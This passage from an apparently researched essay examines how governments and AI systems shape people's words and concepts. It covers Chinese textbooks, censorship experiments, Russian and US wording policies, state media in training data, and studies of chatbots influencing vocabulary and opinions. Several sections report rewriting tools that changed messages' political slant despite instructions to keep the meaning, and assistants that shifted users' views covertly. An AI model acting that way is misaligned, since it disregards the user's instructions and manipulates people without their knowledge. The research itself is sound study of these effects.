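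Workplace training is further evidence, because employers use it to teach a concept to many adults. Heather Antecol and Deborah Cobb-Clark (2003), in *Does Sexual Harassment Training Change Attitudes?*, analysed a survey of US federal employees. Trained employees were more likely to consider unwanted sexual remarks, touching and pressure for dates to be harassment, and the difference was larger among men. Training may not explain the whole difference, because agencies that took the problem more seriously may have trained more people and also attracted staff who already disapproved. The survey also concerned what people would call harassment in general, and a woman who classifies a remark as harassment on a questionnaire may still take one from her manager as a joke.

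## What happens when institutions try to set a population's vocabulary?

Employers can teach their staff what counts as harassment. Governments have tried something similar with whole populations by rewriting schoolbooks, blocking foreign news and punishing people for using the wrong word. These attempts last months or years, unlike most experiments on wording, and a few allow a fair comparison between people who were exposed to the official version and people who were not.

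### A new politics textbook in China

Chinese students take a subject called ideological and political education, which the China Media Project's *The CMP Dictionary* describes as a way of keeping their ideas in line with the Communist Party's. Between 2004 and 2010, every province except Shanghai adopted new high school politics textbooks. The head of the committee that wrote them expected to influence "an entire generation of young people". Provinces switched in different years, and each began with students entering high school, so students a year apart studied different books.

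In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timetable to measure how the new books affected students' political opinions. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They compared how opinions changed in provinces that switched books and in provinces that did not. Suppose that in a province that switched, students' average trust in officials rose from 3.0 under the old books to 3.3 a year later under the new ones, while in provinces that did not switch, it rose from 3.1 to 3.2 over the same year. The difference between the two rises, 0.2, is attributed to the new books, provided that trust would otherwise have changed equally everywhere. This assumption is reasonable because the researchers found almost no sign that opinions were already shifting before a province switched.

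The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones. Students read about "socialist democracy", in which citizens take part in politics while one party stays in charge. They also read that participation without the Party's leadership is "disorderly" and that markets left to themselves cause waste and instability.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic but were more doubtful about free markets and about letting ordinary people decide. Most of these differences were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, at most about half the average effect of a frame on attitudes. But framing experiments usually measure opinions within minutes, and some of these students had left school three years earlier. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that, on the median question, 8 per cent of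 the students who would otherwise have rejected the official view accepted it because of the new books. In a class of 100 where 50 would have disagreed, that is four students.

The books did not achieve everything the government wanted. They had no clear effect on students' sense of national identity, and students became, if anything, less willing to put the environment first. The researchers also gave a paper questionnaire to 347 students who had not answered the online survey. The results on trust and markets were similar, but the doubts about ordinary people's judgement did not reappear.

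It is less clear whether the books changed the students' concept of democracy. When the survey asked directly which characteristics belong to a democracy, students of the new books put popular participation first slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They had also learned some facts, and more of them knew, for example, that Chinese villages elect their heads. A student who learns this may rate her country as more democratic without changing what she means by the word. The study is good evidence that a government can change political attitudes through schools, but much weaker evidence that it can change concepts.

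### Giving students uncensored news

Two of the same economists, Chen and Yang (2019), then tested what happens when censorship stops. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used software to reach blocked websites, then gave a random two-thirds of the rest free access to such software for 18 months.

Only 55 per cent of students who received the software and nothing else activated it, while 86 per cent of those who won a free video streaming account activated the account within a week. The students who used the software regularly preferred Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5 per cent of them often visited foreign news sites.

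A randomly chosen group of students also received encouragement for four months. For the first two months, newsletters told them about blocked news sites and explained that these often covered events differently from Chinese media. The newsletters made no visible difference to what students read. In the next two months, the researchers sent four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students began reading the site, and many kept reading it for the year after the quizzes stopped. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), the encouraged students spent about nine minutes on it in the week of the Cultural Revolution's fiftieth anniversary, compared with about two minutes for students who had only the software. When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent of the encouraged students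 paid to renew it.

Chen and Yang think the students had stayed away from the sites because they underestimated how much they would learn. Fear probably wasn't the reason, since $2.50 is little compensation for a serious risk, and the students already knew about the sites from the newsletters. Chen and Yang compare the problem to a gambler facing an unfamiliar slot machine. If she believes it pays badly, she never plays it and never finds out that she is wrong. A small bribe to play a few times can change her behaviour for good. The researchers acknowledge that habit, or having already dealt with the nuisance of setting up the software, could also explain why students kept reading.

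Yang concluded that "we need to tell people where to look". His own experiment suggests that telling them is not enough, because the newsletters were meant to do that. Someone who has never used an idea has little basis for judging how useful it would be to her, and may have no reason to look for it. Wendy Sanford, for example, is unlikely to have searched a library for "postpartum depression" before she heard the term at a workshop. So an unfamiliar concept can be freely available for years and still reach few of the people it would help.

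Reading foreign news substantially changed the students' views and plans. On a scale from 0 to 10, those given both software and encouragement trusted the central government 1.6 points less than the others. They were also more likely to have heard of protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere. About 21 per cent of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who had been reading foreign news. But the readers were no more likely to protest or to vote in local elections.

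Little of this knowledge spread to other students. When a student had learned about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know of it too. Chen and Yang calculate that at this rate the news would not reach the whole student body, even if many more students had the software, unless somebody also encouraged them to use it. Their experiment ended in 2017 and was mainly about facts, so it cannot show whether students also came to classify familiar things differently.

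### Russia's "special military operation"

Unlike China's textbook authors, Russia's government has used threats to control which words people use. In February 2022 it invaded Ukraine and called the invasion a "special military operation". Two days later the media regulator ordered ten news outlets to delete reports that described it as an attack, an invasion or a declaration of war. In March, parliament made spreading "false information" about the armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and introduced fines for "discrediting" them. Neither law mentions the word "war", so people have to guess which statements are safe. That July a court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, to seven years in prison for saying at a council meeting that the invasion was a war and that children were dying in it.

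Russian officials have not kept to the rule against calling the invasion of Ukraine a war. Vladimir Putin spoke of ending "this war" in December 2022, and his spokesman said in 2024 that the operation had become a war once Western countries joined in. Nationalists such as the former commander Igor Girkin called it a war while demanding that the army fight harder. Since both supporters and opponents used the word, the authorities seem to have punished people more for criticism than for the word itself.

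The official phrase does make the invasion sound brief and limited, a job for professional soldiers, whereas in a war anyone's son may have to fight. That distinction became hard to maintain in September 2022, when the government called up 300,000 reservists. The Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, found that the share of people who were very worried about events in Ukraine rose from 37 per cent in August to 56 per cent in September. By October, 57 per cent wanted peace talks. The government was still using the official phrase, so it evidently did not stop people from noticing a danger to their own families.

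Large majorities have nevertheless told Levada that they support the army's actions in Ukraine, beginning with 81 per cent in March 2022. It is unclear how many were sincere. In the spring of 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians online, using the list method that Frye's team had used to measure support for Putin. When asked directly, 71 per cent said they supported the war, but the list method estimated support at 61 per cent. Some people were therefore lying, though most of the declared support in this sample was probably sincere. The method can't correct for people too frightened to take part, and an online sample may not represent the country.

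None of these figures shows how much the official phrase contributed to support for the invasion. State television also told viewers that Ukraine was run by Nazis and that NATO was about to attack, and a viewer who believed this might support the invasion whatever it was called. A researcher could test the phrase's effect by asking half of a sample about a "war" and the other half about a "special military operation", but would risk prosecution for doing so in Russia.

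### Flagged words and "Latinx" in the United States

American officials have less power over what citizens say, but they control government documents and funding. In March 2025 the *New York Times* published a list of nearly 200 words that federal agencies under President Trump had told staff to limit or avoid, including "women", "bias", "inequality" and "climate crisis". Some memos ordered staff to remove words from public websites, while others only advised caution. Agencies also searched grant proposals for certain words to identify proposals for officials to review. These searches can easily flag unrelated work, because "bias", for example, is also a technical term in statistics.

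An episode from Trump's first term suggests that people may adapt their wording without changing their beliefs. National Public Radio found in 2017 that the number of National Science Foundation grants with "climate change" in their title or summary had fallen by about 40 per cent in a year, while phrases such as "extreme weather" had become more common. Scientists said they were choosing their words to protect their funding, and there is no reason to think their views on the climate had changed.

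Rules like these could still affect what the public notices, because governments also collect statistics. In 2025 federal agencies removed questions about gender identity from several national surveys. If crime surveys do not record whether victims are transgender, nobody can use them to show that transgender people are attacked more often than others, even if people talk freely about the subject. Researchers would then lack the independent count of injuries that Felstiner and colleagues' method requires.

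The public does not automatically follow the government's choice of words. When Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America", 71 per cent of Americans in a Marquette Law School poll opposed the change. But the poll was taken within weeks of the announcement, and people can get used to a name they dislike.

Pressure from the left did no better with "Latinx". Activists and academics promoted it as a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina", and many universities, companies and politicians adopted it. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 23 per cent of Hispanic adults had heard of the word and 3 per cent used it for themselves. By 2023, 47 per cent had heard of it, but only 4 per cent used it. Three-quarters of those who knew the word thought nobody should use it for the Hispanic population as a whole.

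Low use of "Latinx" doesn't necessarily mean that people reject the idea behind it, since someone can support equality for non-binary people and still say "Latino". But using the word may have hurt politicians. In experiments by Marcel Roman and Amanda Sahar d'Urso, Latinos were less likely to support a politician who said "Latinx" than one who said "Latino". In 2023, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders banned the word from state documents.

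"Hispanic" was also partly an official creation, but it had a very different history. In the 1970s many of the people it now covers thought of themselves as Mexican, Puerto Rican or Cuban. The sociologist G. Cristina Mora describes how census officials, activists and Spanish-language broadcasters promoted a common category because each had a use for it. Activists could claim funds for a large national minority, for example, and broadcasters could sell advertisers a national audience. In 2019, 61 per cent of Hispanic adults preferred the term to "Latino" or "Latinx". But even after decades of seeing the category on official forms, more of them usually described themselves by their family's country of origin than by any of these labels.

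### How people get round official words

Irony is one way to escape an official vocabulary, because it turns the approved word into a complaint. After China's leaders began to speak of building a "harmonious society" in the 2000s, internet users said that deleted posts had been "harmonised". When censors started watching for that word, people wrote "river crab", which sounds similar in Chinese. Russians mocked "special military operation", the official term for the invasion of Ukraine, by joking that Tolstoy's *War and Peace* was now called *Special Operation and Peace*.

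Coded terms let people continue a conversation that a censor is trying to stop. After Chinese platforms restricted the #MeToo hashtag in 2018, women wrote "rice bunny", which is pronounced *mi tu*. Chaya Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues had already tested this kind of substitution in 2015. They took posts that the Chinese social network Weibo had censored and replaced the sensitive words with similar-sounding ones. The new versions stayed online three times as long, and most readers understood 99 per cent of them.

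In the Siberian city of Tyumen, Alisa Klimentova wrote "No to w*r" in Russian on the pavement, with some of the letters starred out. She told the court that the starred-out word was *vobla*, a kind of dried fish, which she disliked. The judge dropped the case. A higher court sent it back and she was eventually fined, but by then "No to vobla" had become a popular joke.

Codes offer limited protection against control over concepts because the reader must already know what they stand for. A woman who has never heard of #MeToo learns nothing about it from a picture of a rabbit and a bowl of rice. Much private speech has the same limitation, including the grumbling that Scott calls the hidden transcript. These methods help people who already have a concept keep using it, but do less to pass it on to strangers.

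Foreign sources can supply new concepts, but few people consult them without encouragement, as the Beijing students showed. Censorship itself sometimes prompts people to look. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Users who wanted their photographs back got software to bypass the block, and many then visited other forbidden sites for the first time. Censors attract less attention when they block things people don't yet know they want.

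### Saying it and believing it

A survey of people who live under an official vocabulary may record only what they have learned to say. To reduce this risk, Cantoni and colleagues asked for opinions in private and avoided questions that looked like an exam. The answers varied widely, and 65 per cent of students rated their trust in local government as middling or low. The new books affected cautious students no more than bold ones. They also raised trust in officials but not in banks or charities, so students had not just learned to sound more trusting in general. The researchers concede that a curriculum might change which opinions people think acceptable. Their checks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation but do not rule it out.

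Chen and Yang had two further checks. Before the experiment, they used the list method to ask whether students completely trusted the central government. About 70 per cent did not, almost exactly the proportion who said so when asked directly. The researchers also paid students for accurate economic forecasts, which gave them a reason to state what they really expected. Those who had read foreign news predicted Chinese growth of 5.9 per cent, nearly a point lower than the others. They were also more optimistic about American growth, and their forecasts for it were further from the eventual figure. So their beliefs had changed, though not always to more accurate ones.

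Official language may keep people quiet even if they do not believe it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang found in 2015 that Chinese students with more political education were no more satisfied with their system of government, but they thought the government was better at keeping control and were less willing to join in dissent. Huang's explanation is that people see a government as strong if it can make everybody sit through its slogans. His evidence is weaker than Cantoni and colleagues', because students who differ in their exposure to political education may differ in other ways. But if he is right, an official vocabulary can keep people from contesting what they notice, even when it does not change their opinions.

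### When official words take hold

The threat of punishment quickly changes what people say in public, but by itself it seems to change little else. American scientists dropped the term "climate change" within a year because money was at stake, and they would presumably use it again as soon as it was safe. Teaching people a vocabulary takes longer to work, but the effects last longer.

Half a century of democracy and free debate did not undo the antisemitism that Germans had learned as children under the Nazis. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that committed antisemites were two to three times as common among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis as in the whole population. The effect was greatest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, apparently because children absorbed the teaching best where it agreed with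 what they heard at home. Growing up in wartime might explain why this generation differed from others, but it would not easily explain the differences between districts.

Schooling can also fail or backfire when families have a strong account of their own. After the First World War, Ohio and Indiana banned the teaching of German in elementary schools, hoping to make German-American children more American. The economist Vasiliki Fouka found that the affected children were later more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their children German names, and less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War. Family influence may also explain why China's textbooks changed students' opinions of officials more than their sense of who they were, since teenagers learn most of what they know about government at school but learn about their identity at home from birth.

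Rival sources and earlier knowledge also mattered in Beijing. Foreign news had its largest effects on students who had known least about censored events, and on those from poorer families or without a parent in the Party, who may have had fewer other ways to hear about them. Chen and Yang advise caution because they compared so many subgroups. Still, the pattern fits the American cases, in which people who were offered "Latinx" already had several words for themselves and heard others argue about the new one. They could also test the word against their own lives every day, whereas a Beijing student who has never heard of a protest has nothing to compare with the official silence about it.

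## How do AI systems change the words and framings people use?

Russia's government promoted the phrase "special military operation" while threatening people who criticised the war. AI systems can spread a phrase without threats, because people ask them for drafts, summaries and explanations and often keep the wording. The company that built the system may not have chosen that wording and may not even know about it.

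### Where a chatbot's wording comes from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from a huge collection of text. Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to help her describe a manager who shouts at her every week. If most people who wrote about such managers in that collection called them "difficult", the reply is more likely to contain that word than "bullying". Developers then tune the model, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, and raters may prefer tactful ones. Developers can also add standing instructions that users don't see, such as to avoid taking sides in disputes at work.

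If a worker tells an AI system that her manager is bullying her, the reply will probably repeat the word "bullying". If she says only that her manager shouts at her, the category in the reply depends on the model's training and instructions. A model's default categories therefore probably have the most influence on people who do not yet have a concept for what is happening to them.

A developer can also set out to change how its system presents things. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, presented its AI-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, as a response to bias in Wikipedia. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. Many Grokipedia articles closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts, but a considerable number did not, and these tended to be further to the right politically than Wikipedia's.

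### State media in the training text

Governments can influence a model without contacting its developer, because developers collect much of their training text from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced this influence mainly through China. They searched a public collection of Chinese web text used for training for long runs of words from two sources: newspaper articles scripted by the government, and an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64 per cent of the collection and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so excluding official sites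 would have left most of them in.

Companies do not publish what they train their commercial models on, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They gave several models the first ten words of distinctive official phrases. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Extra training on other state-controlled news and on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. For example, when the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy,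 the original model's answer was yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democracy whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy". The Chinese textbooks that Cantoni and colleagues studied presented "socialist democracy" in much the same way. The new answer depends on a different idea of what counts as a democracy, so the training changed a concept as well as an opinion, though only in a model.

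Commercial models answer as one would expect if they had learned from similar text. Nine people compared ChatGPT's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. This alone is weak evidence of state influence, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China for other reasons. The researchers also looked at 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. But countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and the researchers used language models to judge the answers in this comparison.

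Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same relationship for GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models in the original study. Solomon Messing, one of the study's authors, finds that newer models tend to be even more positive about China when the question is in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional, but some governments may now be trying to exert it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes a pro-Russian network of websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's main aim was apparently to get into training data, not to reach human readers, so TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian text. Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed because there is less other text to dilute the official version. *The World as Viewed by 136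 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million articles from state media, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web text available for training in Uyghur, a minority language spoken mainly in China.

All of this concerns supply, the first of the five links. Researchers have to study a model's users to learn whether they adopt its words and framings.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

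Early versions of ChatGPT used some English words far more often than people did, especially "delve". Scientists then began to use "delve" more in their papers, but they may just have pasted in ChatGPT's sentences. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted a word, because speakers choose their own words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for the words ChatGPT overused in podcasts. The July 2026 version of their study covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes in English. They excluded scripted episodes by training a program on human ratings of how spontaneous a recording sounded.

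Researchers used the synthetic-control method to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. They combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a weighted average whose frequency had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The average's frequency after the release is their estimate of how common "delve" would otherwise have been. For example, if both appeared in 20 of every 1,000 episodes before the release, and a year later the average was still at 20 but "delve" was at 29, the researchers would attribute the extra 9 per 1,000 to ChatGPT. They left close synonyms out of the average because ChatGPT might have affected those too.

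Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than this method predicted. The increase was a little over 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and only about 9 per cent in a sample drawn regardless of subject. In sports podcasts, use of the word fell slightly. The effect therefore seems concentrated among people who probably read a lot of AI-written text.

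Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common than predicted. Some podcast hosts may have said "delve" only because they were discussing ChatGPT's style, but that would hardly explain the rise of "boast" and "meticulous". A general change in how people talk is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers found no similar jump when they repeated the analysis with earlier, made-up release dates for ChatGPT.

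Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 per cent below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts. By then journalists and social media users had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, so speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had also released newer models that used it less. The study's data cannot show which mattered more. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their predicted levels.

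Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. In a game, participants identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions and also described pictures aloud themselves. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Participants used a given word 61 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it, but only 17 per cent if it had used the synonym. They then did three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. The gap had narrowed only slightly, to 58 against 23 per cent. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

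People adopt each other's words in conversation to a similar extent, so the effect is not peculiar to AI. But one model can use the same word with hundreds of millions of people, while a friend who says "mug" influences only a few. The delay was only three minutes, and the researchers did not test whether participants still preferred "mug" the next day.

### What does "delve" show about concepts?

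Someone who says "delve into the data" instead of "explore the data" has only changed a word. She still groups the same activities together, expects the same things of them, and can notice and complain about everything she could before. These studies are therefore good evidence that people pick up words from AI systems without realising it, but they provide no evidence that people pick up concepts.

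Concepts may spread less readily than words. Swapping one synonym for another takes little effort, but a new way of classifying one's manager has to compete with the opinions of colleagues who have heard him shout and with what one already thinks of him. Concepts that do spread may be harder to notice and resist, however. People can avoid "delve" once they know where it comes from, but a habit of regarding a shouting manager as a communication problem carries no obvious mark of its origin.

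A researcher could test this by adapting the chatbot game. The chatbot might describe the same unpaid weekend shift as "flexibility" to some participants and "unpaid overtime" to others. Later, without the chatbot, participants would read about new cases and judge whether anyone had done something wrong. If the two groups differed only in the phrases they used, they would have adopted a label, but if they also objected to different cases, the chatbot's wording would have changed what they recognised as wrong.

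### Writing with a biased assistant

Several experiments have looked at opinions instead of vocabulary. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text arguing for one side. According to AIhub, these people were about twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey moved the same way, and most did not notice that the assistant was biased. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, thinks writing with an assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts.

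One explanation is that people wanted to be consistent. A participant who had just posted that social media does harm might give the same answer in a survey without having changed her mind. Later work by some of the same researchers makes this less likely. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants again moved towards the assistant's position, and Scientific American reports that even those who did not use its suggestions moved. Those people had not put any AI-written sentences in their own text that they might want to stay consistent with. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote also had a stronger effect than similar material presented as ordinary text.

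In the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers had measured the opinions of 1,097 people on four topics weeks beforehand, so they could see that individuals' views had shifted. They also tried warning participants about the bias before the task or telling them about it afterwards. Such warnings often protect people against misinformation, but neither reduced the shift. By contrast, people seem to have stopped using "delve" once they connected it with AI.

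These assistants were deliberately and consistently biased. A commercial assistant that sometimes suggests one side and sometimes the other would presumably have less effect. The experiments show what a developer could do with an assistant, which may be much more than existing assistants do by accident. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task. Participants already understood the questions, such as whether the death penalty should be legal, so the results resemble framing effects and ordinary persuasion more than learning a new concept. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how an assistant's suggestions introduce new ideas into a person's writing.

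### Accurate histories with a slant

People often ask chatbots for facts rather than opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether a factually accurate answer can still shift a reader's politics. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Each person read summaries from one of four sources: Wikipedia, GPT-4o with no political instructions, GPT-4o with a liberal slant, or GPT-4o with a conservative slant. Participants then gave opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

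| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The second row is the most interesting because nobody had asked for a slant. An effect of 0.14 would raise support for a policy from 50 to about 56 per cent, under the assumptions used earlier for framing experiments. This effect is about a third of the average framing effect on attitudes.

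The result is fragile, though. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, the ordinary GPT-4o summaries had no clear effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured there being no effect. If none of the three groups were affected, the overall effect would also have to be close to zero. The evidence for the deliberately liberal summaries is firmer, since they moved all three groups by similar amounts. The experiment shows that GPT-4o and Wikipedia differ, but it can't show which is slanted, because Wikipedia is not a neutral standard. The choice of events probably doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4o tended to produce liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events.

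### When a rewriting tool changes the message

A study by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam found that AI tools can change the meaning of messages people ask them to polish. According to *Az AI észrevétlenül megváltoztatja az üzeneteink értelmét, ami a közvéleményt is átformálhatja*, a Hungarian press report by Qubit, the researchers gave political messages to models from Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. The models changed the messages' political slant even when told to keep the original meaning.

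Some changes were crude, as when Alibaba's model reversed a claim that Jesus never existed and Mistral's turned the hashtag "climatechangehoax" into "ClimateAction". Others would be easier to miss, as when Meta's model added to a sentence opposing abortion that the procedure could be "a necessary choice for survivors". Most models moved texts in a liberal direction on subjects such as feminism and gun ownership. Grok's tool for explaining posts leaned the other way, which the researchers attribute to xAI's instruction to question mainstream narratives.

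These examples do not show how often senders miss a change. Many people would notice that their hashtag now means the opposite, but someone in a hurry might accept an extra clause. As Qubit describes it, the study did not measure whether readers changed their minds. The researchers mainly worry that small changes could add up over millions of messages and move public opinion. This is plausible if the changes mostly go in one direction, but the effects of tools that lean different ways would partly cancel out.

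Readers usually attribute what an AI-rewritten message says to its sender. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore defines distortion by how readers perceive a writer and her views, rather than by how the text has changed. If AI softens a message opposing abortion, a colleague who reads it will think the sender is less firmly opposed than she is. If enough messages change like this, people could misjudge what others believe, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

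Summaries can change a message too. *LLMs are metaphor machines*, an article on AI-generated writing, cites an evaluation by the Norwegian Board of Technology in which AI summaries sometimes added interpretations and altered nuances. A summary can also leave out a detail that would have made a reader object.

### Do people's texts become more alike?

If many people use the same few models, their writing may converge even if none of the models has a political slant. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. An Indian writer who accepts a suggestion to describe her favourite festival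 as an American might loses some of the detail that mattered to her.

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI and shared language, brings together other results of this kind. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI system, but those stories were also more alike. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues (2026) argue in a review that language models are making human expression and thought more uniform. Much of the research that could support this claim examines what people write while a model is helping them, so it is stronger evidence about expression than about thought.

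In an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, essays became more alike when people wrote with a model that its developers had tuned to follow instructions, but not when they used an earlier, untuned version. This suggests that the tuning was responsible, rather than the training text. Padmakumar and He also separated the sentences that people wrote from those the model supplied. People's own sentences were as varied as before, at least within one session, so the essays became more alike because of the sentences the model supplied.

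AI-assisted text is already common in some fields. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that language models were used on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By the end of that year, AI had helped produce about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases. In peer reviews for several AI conferences, the share of AI-assisted text was higher when reviewers were close to the deadline. People probably accept a model's wording more readily when they lack the time to find their own.

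### How a suggestion could become a norm

Liapis and Panagopoulos ask how such effects might add up to a change in a community's language, a process they call recursive semantic normalization. People take up wording that an AI system has generated, reuse it and perhaps write it into rules or templates. It then becomes part of the language that others learn from. This loop runs through people, so it can continue even if developers never train another model. It becomes tighter if they train new models on the resulting text.

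In their account, however much text an AI system generates, it changes the words people use only if they choose its wording, keep that wording in circulation, and would otherwise have used different words. Suppose 20 per cent of employers' notices describe dismissals as "restructuring", while an AI system uses that word in 80 per cent of the notices it drafts. Each year employers replace a tenth of their notices, chosen at random, with AI drafts and keep them. The share of notices that say "restructuring" rises to 26 per cent after one year and to about 45 per cent after five. If the AI system had used the word in only 20 per cent of its drafts, the share would have stayed the same, even as AI wrote more of the notices.

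Some people's choices of wording have much more influence than others'. A student who accepts a phrase in an essay affects only that essay. In a hypothetical example from Liapis and Panagopoulos, a school puts the phrase into its marking criteria and so affects every pupil. They suggest three signs that a common phrase has become a norm: people correct those who don't use it, people expect each other to use it, and institutions write it into official documents.

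They also describe "provenance laundering", the loss of information about where a phrase came from. Once a person uses an AI system's phrase as her own, her listeners judge it by how much they trust her. They can't tell that thousands of others got the same phrase from the same source, so their shared wording may look like independent agreement.

### How far up the ladder does the evidence reach?

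Changes in the distinctions people draw matter more than changes in how often they use a word, which are easier to measure but may mean little. Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible changes on four levels, from words to concepts. They find substantial evidence for changes at the first level, early evidence at the second, only short experiments at the third and no evidence at the fourth.

| Rung | What would change | Evidence so far | What researchers have yet to show |
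|---|---|---|---|
| Words | People use some words more often | Yakura and colleagues' podcasts and experiment | That people keep the words for years |
| Phrases and types of text | Different people's texts resemble each other | Agarwal and colleagues; Padmakumar and He | That the resemblance remains when people write without AI |
| Framings and arguments | People stress different considerations or take different positions | Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues; Shu and colleagues | That the effects outlast a single session |
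| Concepts | People draw different distinctions or reach different conclusions from them | None | That any such change has happened |

This grading seems right, but the work on state media falls outside it because that work concerns what models produce, not what people do. The rewriting study belongs at the third level only as evidence about texts. If the tools are popular, the arguments in circulation may already have changed without anyone's own views changing.

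The lack of evidence for the fourth rung may reflect how little anyone has looked for it. Most of the studies above took place within a few years of ChatGPT's release, and people's concepts may take longer to change. But Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that their theory may be right only about superficial matters. They write that if people use AI systems heavily for years and still draw the same distinctions as before, the process is real but semantically shallow.

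Researchers could look for AI's influence in the definitions that institutions write down. Workplace policies would be a good place to start, since many employers could ask an AI system to draft one. A researcher could compare the definitions of harassment in policies from firms that adopted such tools early and late, and check whether the early adopters moved towards the definition that the models usually give. That would show a change in the official concept, but staff who have never read the policy may go on judging their manager as they did before. The researcher would therefore also have to ask employees at both kinds of firm about the same incidents.

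## Could an influential AI system weaken a population's ability to challenge its arrangements?

Suppose that thousands of employers let an AI system draft their harassment policies, and that their staff later complain less. To attribute the drop in complaints to the AI system, one would have to show that its definition of harassment entered the policies, that staff adopted it, and that they then did not report incidents they once would have. Likewise, the claim that an AI system could weaken a population's ability to challenge its arrangements needs five premises, one for each link in the causal chain.

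| Link | Premise | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
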